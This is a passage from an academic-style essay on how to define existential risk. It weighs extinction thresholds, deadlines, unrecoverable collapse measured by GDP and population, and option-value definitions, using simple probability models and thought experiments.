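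Most readers would probably be astonished to learn that the death of everyone they know might not count as human extinction if we left successors. That is a good reason to name *Homo sapiens* in a law or a public survey. Researchers who care about successors can add a second question about whether there are any. The objection about slow evolution is also much weaker once the definition includes a date, because natural selection won't turn us into a new species by 2100.

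### What "premature" means

On one reading, an extinction is premature if it comes before physics makes it unavoidable. This reading requires almost no value judgements, but it covers nearly every imaginable extinction, including the end of a civilisation that has flourished for a hundred billion years. Ord's reading, which depends on whether humanity has fulfilled its potential, brings back the disputes about values that the definition was meant to avoid.

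A definition that counted only extinctions people could have prevented would exclude extinction by a giant comet that nobody could deflect, which most people would want to include.

The simplest way to avoid disagreement over what counts as "premature" extinction is to specify extinction before a date such as 2100, since hardly anyone believes that humanity will have lasted long enough by then. However, this definition ignores later extinctions. That matters little in a survey, but more in a policy on something like nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

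### How few survivors count as extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction strictly, as an outcome in which nobody is left. A catastrophe that kills billions doesn't count if anyone survives, even if the survivors can't reproduce and will be the last people ever to live.

Finneron-Burns tests the strict definition with a case she calls Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs but can't rebuild the population. Humanity isn't extinct, but she doubts that people who worry about existential risk would be reassured to hear that a few happy people had survived. The definition could set a minimum number of survivors, but she is sceptical that there is a right one, and compares the problem to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants to know what humanity is,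 but someone drafting a definition can choose a number, as legislators do when they set a voting age.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts from specialists and skilled generalists (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The tournament defined extinction as an event that reduces the human population to below 5,000. A footnote in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the same threshold, and *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, adds that this threshold "didn't require literal extinction".

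Other researchers use different numbers. Population biologists usually count a species as extinct when its population falls to a small threshold. In *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025), that threshold can be as low as one individual. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), a speculative paper about falling birth rates, puts the threshold for humans at 10,000 people.

Ideally, the threshold would be the smallest population that could recover. Torres reports that the minimum viable population, below which our species would have too little genetic diversity to persist, may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. The tournament's threshold lies well inside this range, so it counts some disasters from which humanity could recover if the low figure is right, and omits some that would lead to extinction if the high figure is right. Where the survivors live and how scattered they are also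 matter. Three thousand people living together in a fertile valley might have better prospects than six thousand spread across a hundred islands.

The fertility projections in *The Great Filter hypothesis* show how much the choice of population threshold can change the date of extinction in a slow decline. If women everywhere went on having 1.35 children on average, the world's population would fall to 10,000 in the year 3002 and to 1,000 in 3154, so choosing the lower threshold would put extinction about 150 years later. With 0.6 children per woman, the gap shrinks to 54 years, from 2434 to 2488. These figures aren't credible as forecasts, because they assume that birth rates stay low even when only a few thousand people remain. The choice of threshold might matter little after an asteroid impact, when the population could fall below both numbers in the same month.

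### By what date

Any estimate of extinction risk also needs a time limit. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* explains why with a simple model of an animal population whose size varies at random. Extinction is eventually certain if the population's long-run growth rate is zero or negative, but the population may last indefinitely if the rate is positive. To assess the risk over a limited period, biologists use the probability that the population falls to the extinction threshold by the end of that period.

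This is different from Pr[T ≤ t | T < ∞], the probability that extinction happens by time t given that it happens at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will ever die out before physics makes it unavoidable, and that half of this chance falls before 2100. The unconditional probability of extinction by 2100 is then 5%, but the conditional probability is 50%. Asking "When will humanity go extinct?" in a survey can lead respondents to think about the conditional probability, which may make them sound far more worried than they are.

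The drafter must also decide how far extinction has to have progressed by the deadline. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct. In one of the article's scenarios, a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. The process begins at once, but humanity won't be extinct until long after most deadlines. Under Congress's wording, such a case arguably counts as soon as the process becomes irreversible, while under the tournament's threshold it counts only when fewer than 5,000 people remain.

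### Agreement about the event and disagreement about its badness

Once the drafter has made these choices, people with opposed values can agree on which events would count as extinction, even if they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

This doesn't make the probability easy to estimate. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. Forecasters also can't learn much from their mistakes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the field as having "slow accuracy feedback". For extinction, the problem is worse than slowness, because people can confirm that humanity survived until 2100 but nobody would be left to confirm that it didn't. A threshold of 5,000 survivors leaves a few possible witnesses, but they would be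 unlikely to count how many people remained.

Torres sorts views about the badness of extinction into three groups and explains them with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over the course of a week. The situation gets worse as the deaths mount, but the groups disagree about how the badness changes when the last person dies. On equivalence views, it levels off, because extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out involves suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, it jumps, because humanity has now lost everything it would have gone on to have, such as future generations, science and art. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held a view of this kind, thought the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% of people dying. On pro-extinctionist views, the badness falls at the last death, because it is better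 for humanity not to exist than to carry on.

Person-affecting views often lead to equivalence views, since an empty world contains nobody for whom it could be bad. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering can lead to pro-extinctionism, because an empty world contains no suffering. Simon Knutsson, whom Torres quotes, regards such a world as the best possible one, although he wouldn't call it good. But nearly all pro-extinctionists oppose killing people to bring about extinction. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

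Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if a pandemic or a nuclear war killed us all, but people disagree about how much we should sacrifice to prevent it. Torres cites a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity survived for another 10 million years with a stable population and an average lifespan of 100 years. That is 62,500 times the eight billion people alive today. Someone who counts each of those future lives equally could think it worth spending tens of thousands of times as much on preventing extinction as someone who counts only the present population. An extinction-only definition lets these two people discuss the same probability, but it doesn't help them agree on how much to spend.

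The disagreement is sharper when extinction involves no early deaths. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, saw nothing wrong with it.

### The test cases

The table applies three versions of the definition to six of the earlier test cases, with the events in each case assumed to begin this century. The versions are the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, the premature extinction of intelligent and sentient life from Earth, and a fall in the human population to below 5,000 by 2100.

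| Case | No *Homo sapiens* left | No intelligent, sentient life from Earth left, prematurely | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Replacement by descendants of another kind | Counts | Doesn't count | Depends on whether the descendants are "people" |
| Extinction by universal free choice | Counts | Counts if premature | Doesn't count |
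| Permanent subsistence after collapse | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts only if fewer than 5,000 survive |
| Contented technological plateau | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Short burst of astronomical suffering | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The last version doesn't count extinction that results from everyone freely choosing not to have children, because many children born in the 2020s would still be alive in 2100, in their seventies. Sidgwick would call this a serious omission, and Narveson would presumably welcome it. A drafter who wants to exclude free choice explicitly could write "involuntary extinction", but this is hard to apply. People in the test case have full information and face no pressure, whereas real people have fewer children partly because housing is expensive or employers are inflexible. Observers will disagree about whether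 an extinction with such causes was voluntary.

Permanent subsistence is a more serious omission, because many people fear it. Without a time limit, all three versions would count the eventual end of the species if it was premature, perhaps hundreds of thousands of years after the collapse, but they wouldn't count the collapse itself. The statutory wording is less clear. Willis and colleagues note that a collapse could lead to extinction by leaving people unable to protect themselves from other dangers such as asteroid impacts. If the survivors' descendants died out this way, the collapse would arguably have been "an outcome that would result in human extinction". On this reading, the phrase covers almost anything that permanently weakens humanity. A drafter who wants to include a sterilising virus but exclude a collapse should require the outcome to make extinction inevitable within a stated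 period, such as 150 years.

Another case from Finneron-Burns shows how the first two versions differ. A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. People are still members of *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. This doesn't count as extinction under the species version, but it probably does under the second, because intelligent life from Earth has gone. The second version may better reflect what has been lost, but it requires officials to declare humanity extinct while eight billion people are still alive.

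### Whether the definition is too narrow

Greaves finds extinction-only definitions too narrow because people who study existential risk are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes that leave survivors, such as permanent subsistence or a lasting tyranny. Finneron-Burns similarly argues that if we would find her own cases as troubling as extinction, we care about more than the presence of our species. She may well be right, but people who value much more than the survival of *Homo sapiens* can still use "extinction" to mean the end of the species.

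Defenders of an extinction-only definition can reply that other terms can cover other outcomes. Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that don't threaten anyone's existence. But she answers that this is only a reason to give the broader concept a different name, and that it would still need a definition. Her answer gives drafters a reason to add a second definition, but not to reject the extinction-only one.

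Congress uses a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", which section 821(6) of the U.S. Code defines as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The forecasting tournament also had a separate question about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the population within five years. None of these terms covers the contented plateau, and that exclusion will suit people who don't regard it as a disaster.

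The reply works only if the other terms are well drafted, and the statute's are only partly so. Its definition of global catastrophic risk covers permanent subsistence but also far milder events, so a disaster that sets civilisation back forever has the same label as one from which people recover in thirty years. Section 821(7) adds the term "global catastrophic and existential threats" for threats that may destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation. This definition doesn't mention extinction, so a threat can meet it without any chance of killing everyone. A hurried reader could conclude that "existential" has two meanings in the same section.

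People may also treat "existential" as the top grade and everything else as less important. An official who can fund only one programme may choose extinction because its label is more alarming, even if a permanent collapse is much more likely. Congress reduced this risk by requiring estimates for both categories. It could have reduced it further by adding a separate category for disasters that people survive but never recover from.

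## Defining existential risk as a collapse without recovery

A recoverability definition counts a fall below a stated level without recovery, a category that Congress left out. It can include permanent subsistence after a collapse, and it usually includes extinction too, since nobody would be left to recover.

"Collapse" is easier to define than "without recovery". Existing definitions of a global catastrophe are based on the damage done, and ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions thresholds of 10 million deaths, $10 trillion in losses, or 10% of the world's population. A definition that calls a collapse unrecoverable also has to specify what happens afterwards. The online essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that writers on the subject rarely define recovery and have no standard definition of it.

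### Four settings

The word "unrecoverable" has no definite meaning until the drafter has settled four things:

- What humanity has to recover, such as its numbers, its economic output, its technology or its institutions.
- To what level. This might be today's level, the level of 1800, or merely the ability to farm.
- Within what time.
- With what probability. Shortly after a disaster, nobody can know whether recovery will come, only how likely it seems.

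The definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, settles only the first two. As *Timeline of existential risk* quotes it, an existential risk could kill everyone, or kill large numbers and leave the survivors "without sufficient means to rebuild society to current standards of living". This measures recovery by living standards and requires a return to today's level, which is demanding. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and the survivors never got beyond the living standards of 1990, the definition would apply, even though few people in 1990 considered their living standards catastrophic.

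*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* instead defines recovery by technology. A civilisation has recovered when it regains roughly the technology with which it could cause its own collapse, which might mean something like the technology of 1945. This definition is sensible for thinking about civilisations that collapse repeatedly, but most readers of a statute wouldn't expect humanity to count as recovered once it can build nuclear weapons again.

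The time limit alone can determine whether a collapse counts as one without recovery. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its ancient peak and did not pass that figure again until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the Western Empire fell. Its decline would count as a collapse without recovery under a limit of 1,000 years, but as a long setback under one of 2,000 years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's wording

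The most careful attempt to fix these settings comes from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked 22 people with opposed views whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity's long-term potential had been destroyed. They settled on an event in which at least one of these things happens:

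- Humanity goes extinct.
- World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100.

World GDP in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic threshold of $1 trillion is around 1% of today's output. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, adjusted for inflation, put the world economy below $1 trillion in 1700 and well above it in 1820. The population threshold of one million people is proportionally much lower, at about one in 8,000 of those now alive. Estimates of the world's population just before farming began, some 12,000 years ago, usually range from 1 million to 10 million.

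A permanent return to the world of 1700 would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, but a permanent return to the world of 1820 would not. This is an odd place for the line, because nearly everyone was poor in both years and the main difference was that there were more people in 1820. If a subsistence farmer produces about $1,000 worth of goods a year, a population of 900 million farmers falls below the threshold and a population of 1.1 billion exceeds it, though the farmers are equally poor in both. Whether the test case of permanent subsistence counts thus depends on how many people the land can feed and how economists value a harvest. The wording leaves open whether to use market exchange rates or adjust for local prices, and this choice can change a poor country's measured output by a factor of two or three.

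The population condition adds almost nothing to the economic one as long as people do the work. Fewer than a million people could have a GDP above $1 trillion only if they produced an average of more than $1 million each per year. The condition matters if machines do the work. Suppose an artificial intelligence kills nearly everyone, keeps 500,000 people alive, and runs an enormous automated economy. GDP would be high, so only the population condition would apply. If it kept 2 million people alive, neither condition would apply. Some people who worry about such takeovers expect a booming economy with some human survivors, so the definition may exclude most of the danger they have in mind.

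### Who counts as human, and who decides

The resolution notes explain how to apply the definition, including on several points that Congress left open. A biological creature counts as human if it descends from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births, if it could have fertile offspring with them, or if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would classify it as *Homo*. Under the first test, our descendants would still count as human however much they evolved over a million years.

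Rosenberg and colleagues also make an exception for digital life, so no existential catastrophe has occurred if all humans choose to become digital entities. They make no such exception if all humans choose not to have children. Someone who thinks that uploading a mind kills the person would want an exception for choosing not to have children, but not for uploading. And if everyone became digital except for 500,000 people who preferred to keep their bodies, the population condition would apply on a literal reading, although nobody had been harmed.

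The notes refer edge cases of this kind to a panel of researchers at the project's funder, half of whom work on global health and well-being and half on the long-term future. A panel can make the definition usable but not neutral, because the definition would leave its members to decide whether a mostly digital humanity had survived based on their own views about what matters. The even split suggests that the team saw this problem.

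### A collapse that ends in extinction

Suppose a war in 2080 reduces humanity to 20 million subsistence farmers, and a volcanic winter kills the last of their descendants 50,000 years later. Anyone who would call a million years of subsistence an existential catastrophe would presumably call this one too, but it is less clear that the definition's wording covers this case.

Read literally, the definition covers this case, because GDP and population are both zero after the last death and so stay below both thresholds for the remaining 950,000 years. But "a human population remaining below 1 million" could imply that a population still exists, in which case the collapse lasted only 50,000 years and does not qualify. The extinction condition doesn't clearly cover the case either, since the study asked about a catastrophe by 2100 and this extinction comes around the year 52,080. One could reply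 that only the cause has to come by 2100, but that would make the condition as broad as the loosest reading of Congress's wording.

The literal reading is surely better. Under the other reading, a collapse that people survive for a million years would count, but not an otherwise identical collapse that wiped them out sooner. Adding "or until humanity goes extinct, if that happens sooner" to the definition would remove the doubt.

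### A simple model of recovery

A small model shows how much depends on this and on the time limit. Suppose that humanity has fallen below the stated level. In each century it has a chance r of recovering and a chance h of dying out, and neither chance changes over time. Let p be the probability that it ever recovers. Recovery comes in the first century with probability r. With probability 1 − r − h neither thing happens, and the survivors enter the next century with the same prospects as before. So:

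p = r + (1 − r − h) × p, which gives p = r / (r + h)

If the chance of recovery per century, r, is 1% and the chance of extinction per century, h, is 0.1%, humanity recovers with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. Recovery is unlikely in any given century, but it is ten times as likely as extinction, so it usually comes first.

In the other 9% of cases humanity dies out without recovering. Almost all of these extinctions happen long before a million years have passed, and the chance that people are still alive and still below the level after a million years is about 1 in 10^48. The share of collapses that are unrecoverable therefore depends on how the 50,000-year case is read, and is 9% if a collapse that ends in early extinction counts and practically zero if it doesn't.

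The figure for h may be too high. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and at a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long. This is weak evidence, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. People in a ruined world might also face worse dangers than their ancestors did. If h is 0.01%, the chance of eventual recovery rises to 99%.

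The time limit matters just as much. The next table shows the probability, ignoring extinction, that humanity has still not recovered after various periods. This is (1 − r) raised to the power of the number of centuries.

| Chance of recovery per century | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
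| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if the chance of recovery is only 1 in 10,000 per century, there is just a 37% chance that humanity stays collapsed for a million years. To be 90% sure that humanity would stay collapsed that long, one would have to believe that the chance of recovery was below about 1 in 95,000 per century. People find such numbers hard to think about, and a respondent who imagines a very long dark age will probably overestimate the chance that it lasts a million years.

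But the model assumes that r is known. Suppose instead that a forecaster is 90% confident that r is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that recovery is impossible, perhaps because the survivors lack some essential resource. The average value of r is then 0.9%, and putting that average into the formula would imply that humanity was practically certain to recover within a million years, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance it never will. Over such a long period, difficulties that only slow recovery hardly matter, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how likely it is that something blocks recovery for good.

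### Why "permanent" is a judgement about probability

Greaves discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe ex post, by what happens later, or ex ante, by what one could expect at the time. The 2024 wording is ex post, because a collapse qualifies only if a million years pass without recovery. That makes the wording neutral, but a question that uses it can't be resolved in 2100. Survivors could at most gather evidence about whether recovery is possible. In the example above, the forecaster's 10% probability that recovery is impossible should rise to 23% after 10,000 years without recovery, and to 94% after 50,000 years.

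Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well over long periods, and that most research on forecasting judgements concerns political events up to two years ahead. They were referring to questions about this century, and a million-year forecast would have to look half a million times further ahead than a two-year one.

An ex ante definition replaces the future fact with a present probability. It might count any collapse after which humanity has less than a 10% chance of regaining the stated level within 10,000 years. Officials could apply this straight away, but they would need to agree on the probability. An adviser who thinks r is 1% would put the chance of recovery in that period at 63%, so the collapse wouldn't count. Another who thinks r is 0.1% would put the chance at 9.5%, so it would count. The two may have the same values and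 have read the same reports. Greaves also asks what kind of probability a definition should use, and here the answer can change which collapses count. A statute that refers to a probability should specify whose it is, for example that of a named scientific body.

Choosing a cut-off for the probability of recovery reintroduces value judgements. A 10% cut-off risks excluding collapses that turn out to be permanent, while a 50% cut-off includes more from which humanity would eventually have recovered. Which mistake is worse depends on what the definition is for and how bad a permanent collapse would be.

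### Evidence on recovery from collapse

People have often rebuilt after terrible disasters. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed some 90% of its buildings, yet the city regained its earlier population in about a decade. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population took around two centuries to recover. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact. No known collapse has killed more than about a fifth of humanity, so history provides little evidence of how survivors would fare with no functioning society anywhere to learn from or trade with.

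Few people have studied that situation, as 80,000 Hours noted in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Rodriguez, a researcher who may have spent more time on it than anyone else, divided the problem in two. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), she asked whether the survivors would soon die out. She left aside how likely the original disaster was and whether the survivors might end up in a permanent dystopia, and called her work a first step rather than a decisive one.

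Her second study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez 2022), bears more directly on r. She considered whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions, given their natural resources, equipment, knowledge, education, numbers, institutions and cultural values. She also considered a demonstration effect, since survivors would see evidence around them that industrialisation is possible, which the first people to industrialise did not have. She concluded that humanity could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. The study is now labelled "outdated research", so it deserves only moderate weight.

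If she is right about both points, how a drafter should classify many collapses depends on the time limit. A recovery that took 5,000 years would be too late under a definition with a 1,000-year limit, but almost instantaneous by the standard of the 2024 wording.

Humanity might recover even from a disaster that killed 99% of people. About 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, they would have libraries, scrap metal, improved crops and probably a few engineers. The main worry is fuel, because the first industrial economies ran on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned a lot of it. Survivors might have to rely on charcoal, wind and water, and nobody has ever industrialised that way.

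History also allows very rough estimates of r. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, so survivors who forgot how to farm would have a good chance of learning again while the climate stayed favourable. The industrial revolution happened only once, after about 110 centuries of farming, which gives a rate of a little under 1% per century. Someone who thinks survivors would more probably fall back to foraging could use the whole history of our species instead, which gives one industrial revolution in 3,000 centuries, or about 0.03% per century. Neither figure is reliable, because a single event can't establish a rate, and we would not be in an industrial society making the estimate if that event had never happened. But the two figures span most of the range in which the choice of time limit matters.

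The rate might also fall over time. A discussion of *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* raises the possibility that rebuilding becomes harder once a society runs out of technical information from earlier civilisations. Books rot, metal rusts, and each failed attempt at industry uses up more of the accessible fuel. In the model, if r starts at 1% and shrinks by one hundredth of its value each century, the chance that humanity never recovers is about 37%, even if it never goes extinct. If r stayed at 1%, that chance would be zero. The essay's author agrees that explicit modelling would be useful but considers it extremely hard, because it would require estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophes of different sizes and the difficulty of recovering from each.

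A society that recovers may also collapse again. The 2024 wording counts a collapse only if it lasts a million unbroken years, so one prosperous year in every hundred thousand would keep it from counting. A definition could avoid this by treating humanity as recovered only after it has stayed above the level for, say, a century.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), co-edited by Centeno, thinks extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse for later progress than today's. If he is right, a definition based only on whether recovery happens leaves out the more important question.

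### Values in the yardstick

Economists can measure GDP without deciding what makes a life good, but choosing GDP as the yardstick for collapse is a value judgment. Suppose that in the 2090s people peacefully give up industry, and that 700 million of them live long, contented lives in farming villages for the next million years. If each produces goods worth $1,300 a year, world GDP is $910 billion. The 2024 wording classes their society as an unrecoverable collapse, but it doesn't count a permanent tyranny with an economy of today's size as one.

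The threshold also applies to total output, not output per person. A world of 10 million people with an average income of $90,000 would have a GDP of $900 billion and fall below the threshold, even if its people were healthy, free and technologically advanced. As with the smaller population in the earlier climate example, whether this is a false positive depends on whether one cares about how many people live or only about how well they live. Using GDP per person would fix this case, but the 1.1 billion subsistence farmers, who are above the threshold on total GDP, would then fall below it.

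A drafter who dislikes GDP has at least three alternatives.

**Population** is the easiest measure to observe. Survivors with no statistical office could tell whether they numbered in the thousands or the millions more easily than they could calculate their GDP in 2022 dollars. The contented villagers would meet a population threshold, since they are far above any plausible minimum. But so would a billion people living in misery, and if the threshold is high, a humanity that has chosen to have fewer children would fail it. Using population assumes that the number of people is what matters, or that it is a good guide to whatever does. The measure also depends heavily on who counts as a person, which is why the 2024 study needed its notes about biologists and digital minds.

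A loss of knowledge or technology is closer to what most people picture as collapse. A commenter on *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* had previously seen the subject discussed only in terms of whether humanity loses agriculture, science or industry. These levels are convenient for writing a definition because observers could usually agree on whether a society farms or has factories. But using them assumes a direction of progress that the anarcho-primitivist whom Torres imagined would reject, since that person would regard the loss of agriculture as the recovery.

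Including **institutions** in the definition would address Belfield's concern. It could require the survivors to regain, for example, courts that can overrule the government and a ban on slavery. The wording can be descriptive, and observers with different values could mostly agree on whether such courts existed. But the list would openly reflect its author's politics, and a drafter in Beijing would write a different one from a drafter in Stockholm. There is still some practical reason to include institutions. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes research linking the survival of technological civilisations to how they govern themselves, use resources and recover from collapse.

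What counts as a successful recovery depends on which of these yardsticks people use. In the online thread *Irrecoverable collapse*, one participant worried that a collapse would raise the later risk of global totalitarianism. Another replied that any global government would need advanced technology and a highly organised society, which implies a high level of recovery. Both can be right, because a world that rebuilds its factories under a totalitarian government has recovered by the technological yardstick but not by the institutional one.

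Yardsticks can also be combined with "or" or "and". The 2024 wording joins GDP and population with "or", so falling below either threshold is enough. This covers more catastrophes but brings in the false positives of both yardsticks. With "and", a society would have to fail on every count. If the definition required both low output and the loss of self-government, the villagers would no longer count as a catastrophe as long as they still ran their own affairs. But the definition would also exclude a well-governed band of survivors who spent a million years on the edge of starvation, a case many people would want to include.

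A drafter could instead define collapse by what people are able to do. The villagers have then not collapsed if they keep the books, seed stock and skills to rebuild an industrial economy within a century or two, if they ever want one. The starving survivors have collapsed, because they want to rebuild but cannot. This separates the two cases better than any threshold for output or population. It also shifts the definition from how much people have to which choices remain open to them.

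## Defining existential risk as the loss of the ability to reflect and change course

An option-value definition leaves open where humanity should head, and requires only that people remain able to work this out and act on the answer. The idea began in economics, where it was applied to forests and dams.

### The economics of irreversible decisions

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when nobody can undo a decision and more information is coming. Suppose a government could clear a forest for farmland worth 6. There is a 50% chance that plants in the forest contain a medicine worth 10, and otherwise the forest is worth nothing. Preserving it forever has an expected value of 5, so clearing it looks better. But if botanists will know in a year whether the plants contain the medicine, the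 government can wait, then keep the forest if they do and clear it if they don't. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, compared with 6 for clearing the forest now.

The chance to learn before deciding raises the value of leaving the forest alone from 5 to 8. Economists call this difference of 3 "quasi-option value", which is what writers on existential risk usually mean by "option value". It doesn't always justify delay. If waiting meant losing more than 2 in value, the government should still clear the forest at once.

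Bostrom applied similar reasoning to humanity's aims in his 2013 article. The government in the example is unsure about a fact, whereas Bostrom worried that we may be confused about value itself, and perhaps can't yet imagine the best outcomes. If so, he argued, preserving our "ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly" has great option value. He offered this as another way of looking at existential risk, and his definition still referred to desirable development. An option-value definition goes further and counts the loss of this ability as the existential catastrophe.

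Ord's Long Reflection would be a period for using the ability to reflect and change course. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that it could be a voluntary public conversation lasting for centuries. People might discuss whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common, or whether different civilisations need a constitution to stop them from destroying each other. Ord called humanity today "pluripotent", biologists' word for cells that can still develop into many kinds of tissue. He thought this might be a rare moment for making unified choices, because people could later fragment by moving to other planets or evolving in different directions.

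MacAskill proposed a more general idea in *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), an essay about what society should aim for as companies try to build superintelligent AI. He defines viatopia as an intermediate state in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The Long Reflection is one proposal for such a state. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

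MacAskill borrows part of his account from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that rational people want certain goods, such as health and freedom of thought, whatever else they want. Societies may have similar all-purpose goods, including scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

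*Why viatopia is important* quotes a different wording from MacAskill, "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". This wording is closer to an option-value definition because it requires only that society be able to guide itself towards such outcomes, even if it is unlikely to do so. Neither wording would work as an option-value definition, though, because "near-best" is an evaluative term and humanity may never have been in viatopia. If we are not on track for a near-best future today, no event can take us off that track, so a definition of catastrophe needs a lower threshold.

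### Two forms of the definition

An option-value definition can take either of these forms:

- Fewer options: an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently and drastically reduces the number of options open to humanity.
- Lost capacity: an existential catastrophe is an event after which humanity can never again reflect on its aims and change course.

In the 2015 thread on Cotton-Barratt and Ord, one commenter attributed to Daniel Dewey the version that defines existential risk as a reduction in options. The commenter called it "kind of doomed" and doubted that anyone could define options objectively and still end up with something we care about.

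Even if someone could count options, the two forms would classify some cases differently. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies permanently out of our reach every year, so humanity is always losing options and will lose a great many over a billion years, but its capacity to change course is unaffected. Conversely, imagine a world with starships, cheap energy and enormous libraries, in which a drug in the water has left everyone unable to wonder whether to live differently. Their machines could serve countless purposes, but people can't choose any except the present one. Under the lost-capacity form, this world is clearly an existential catastrophe. Whether it is one under the fewer-options form depends on whether an option is still open when nobody can choose it.

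The lost-capacity form is therefore the better starting point, but the drafter has to specify what the capacity consists of. It needs at least four things:

- Living reflectors. Somebody has to be left to think about humanity's aims. The drafter must decide whether these have to be human beings.
- Freedom to disagree. People must be able to say that the present course is mistaken, and others must be able to hear them.
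- Retained knowledge. If all records of other ways of living have disappeared, people may not realise that there is anything to choose between.
- Power to act on conclusions. A free debating society in a world run by indifferent machines can reach excellent conclusions and change nothing.

Permanently losing any one of these is enough to lose the ability to reflect and change course. None of them is defined by a good outcome, so the definition can be almost purely descriptive. But humanity has never had all of them in full. Many governments censor their critics, and most people have very little influence over the world's direction. The definition therefore needs a threshold below present conditions, or critics could argue that the catastrophe has already happened.

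"Permanently" also needs defining. Survivors of a nuclear war might have no power over anything beyond their own fields, but if their descendants will rebuild in 5,000 years, humanity has lost the capacity only temporarily. Defining the word therefore requires the same choices about time limits and probabilities as defining an unrecoverable collapse.

### When waiting is worthwhile

To see when the ability to reflect and change course is worth having, suppose two moral views are equally likely to be true, and humanity can make an irreversible choice that suits one of them. The choice has a value of 10 if that view is true and 0 otherwise, so choosing now has an expected value of 5.

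If humanity waits, its successors learn which view is true and act on it with probability p. Otherwise they choose blindly, which is worth 5, as it would be for us. The value of waiting is:

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

This is never less than 5. Even a 20% chance of learning the truth makes waiting worth 6. Waiting appears harmless, which is a large part of the idea's appeal.

But this assumes that successors who fail to learn the truth do no worse than chance. They might do worse, for example because powerful people favour whichever view suits them. Suppose that they pick the true view only one time in five, and so get 2 on average. Waiting is then worth:

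10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Waiting is worth more than 5 only if p is greater than 37.5%. If p is 20%, waiting is worth 3.6, so humanity would do better to toss a coin today.

The required p is also higher when the person deciding now is more confident in the view they favour. The table varies that confidence and still assumes that unsuccessful successors get 2.

| Confidence in the favoured view | Value of choosing now | Waiting is better if p exceeds |
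|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.375 |
| 70% | 7 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.875 |
| 100% | 10 | Never |

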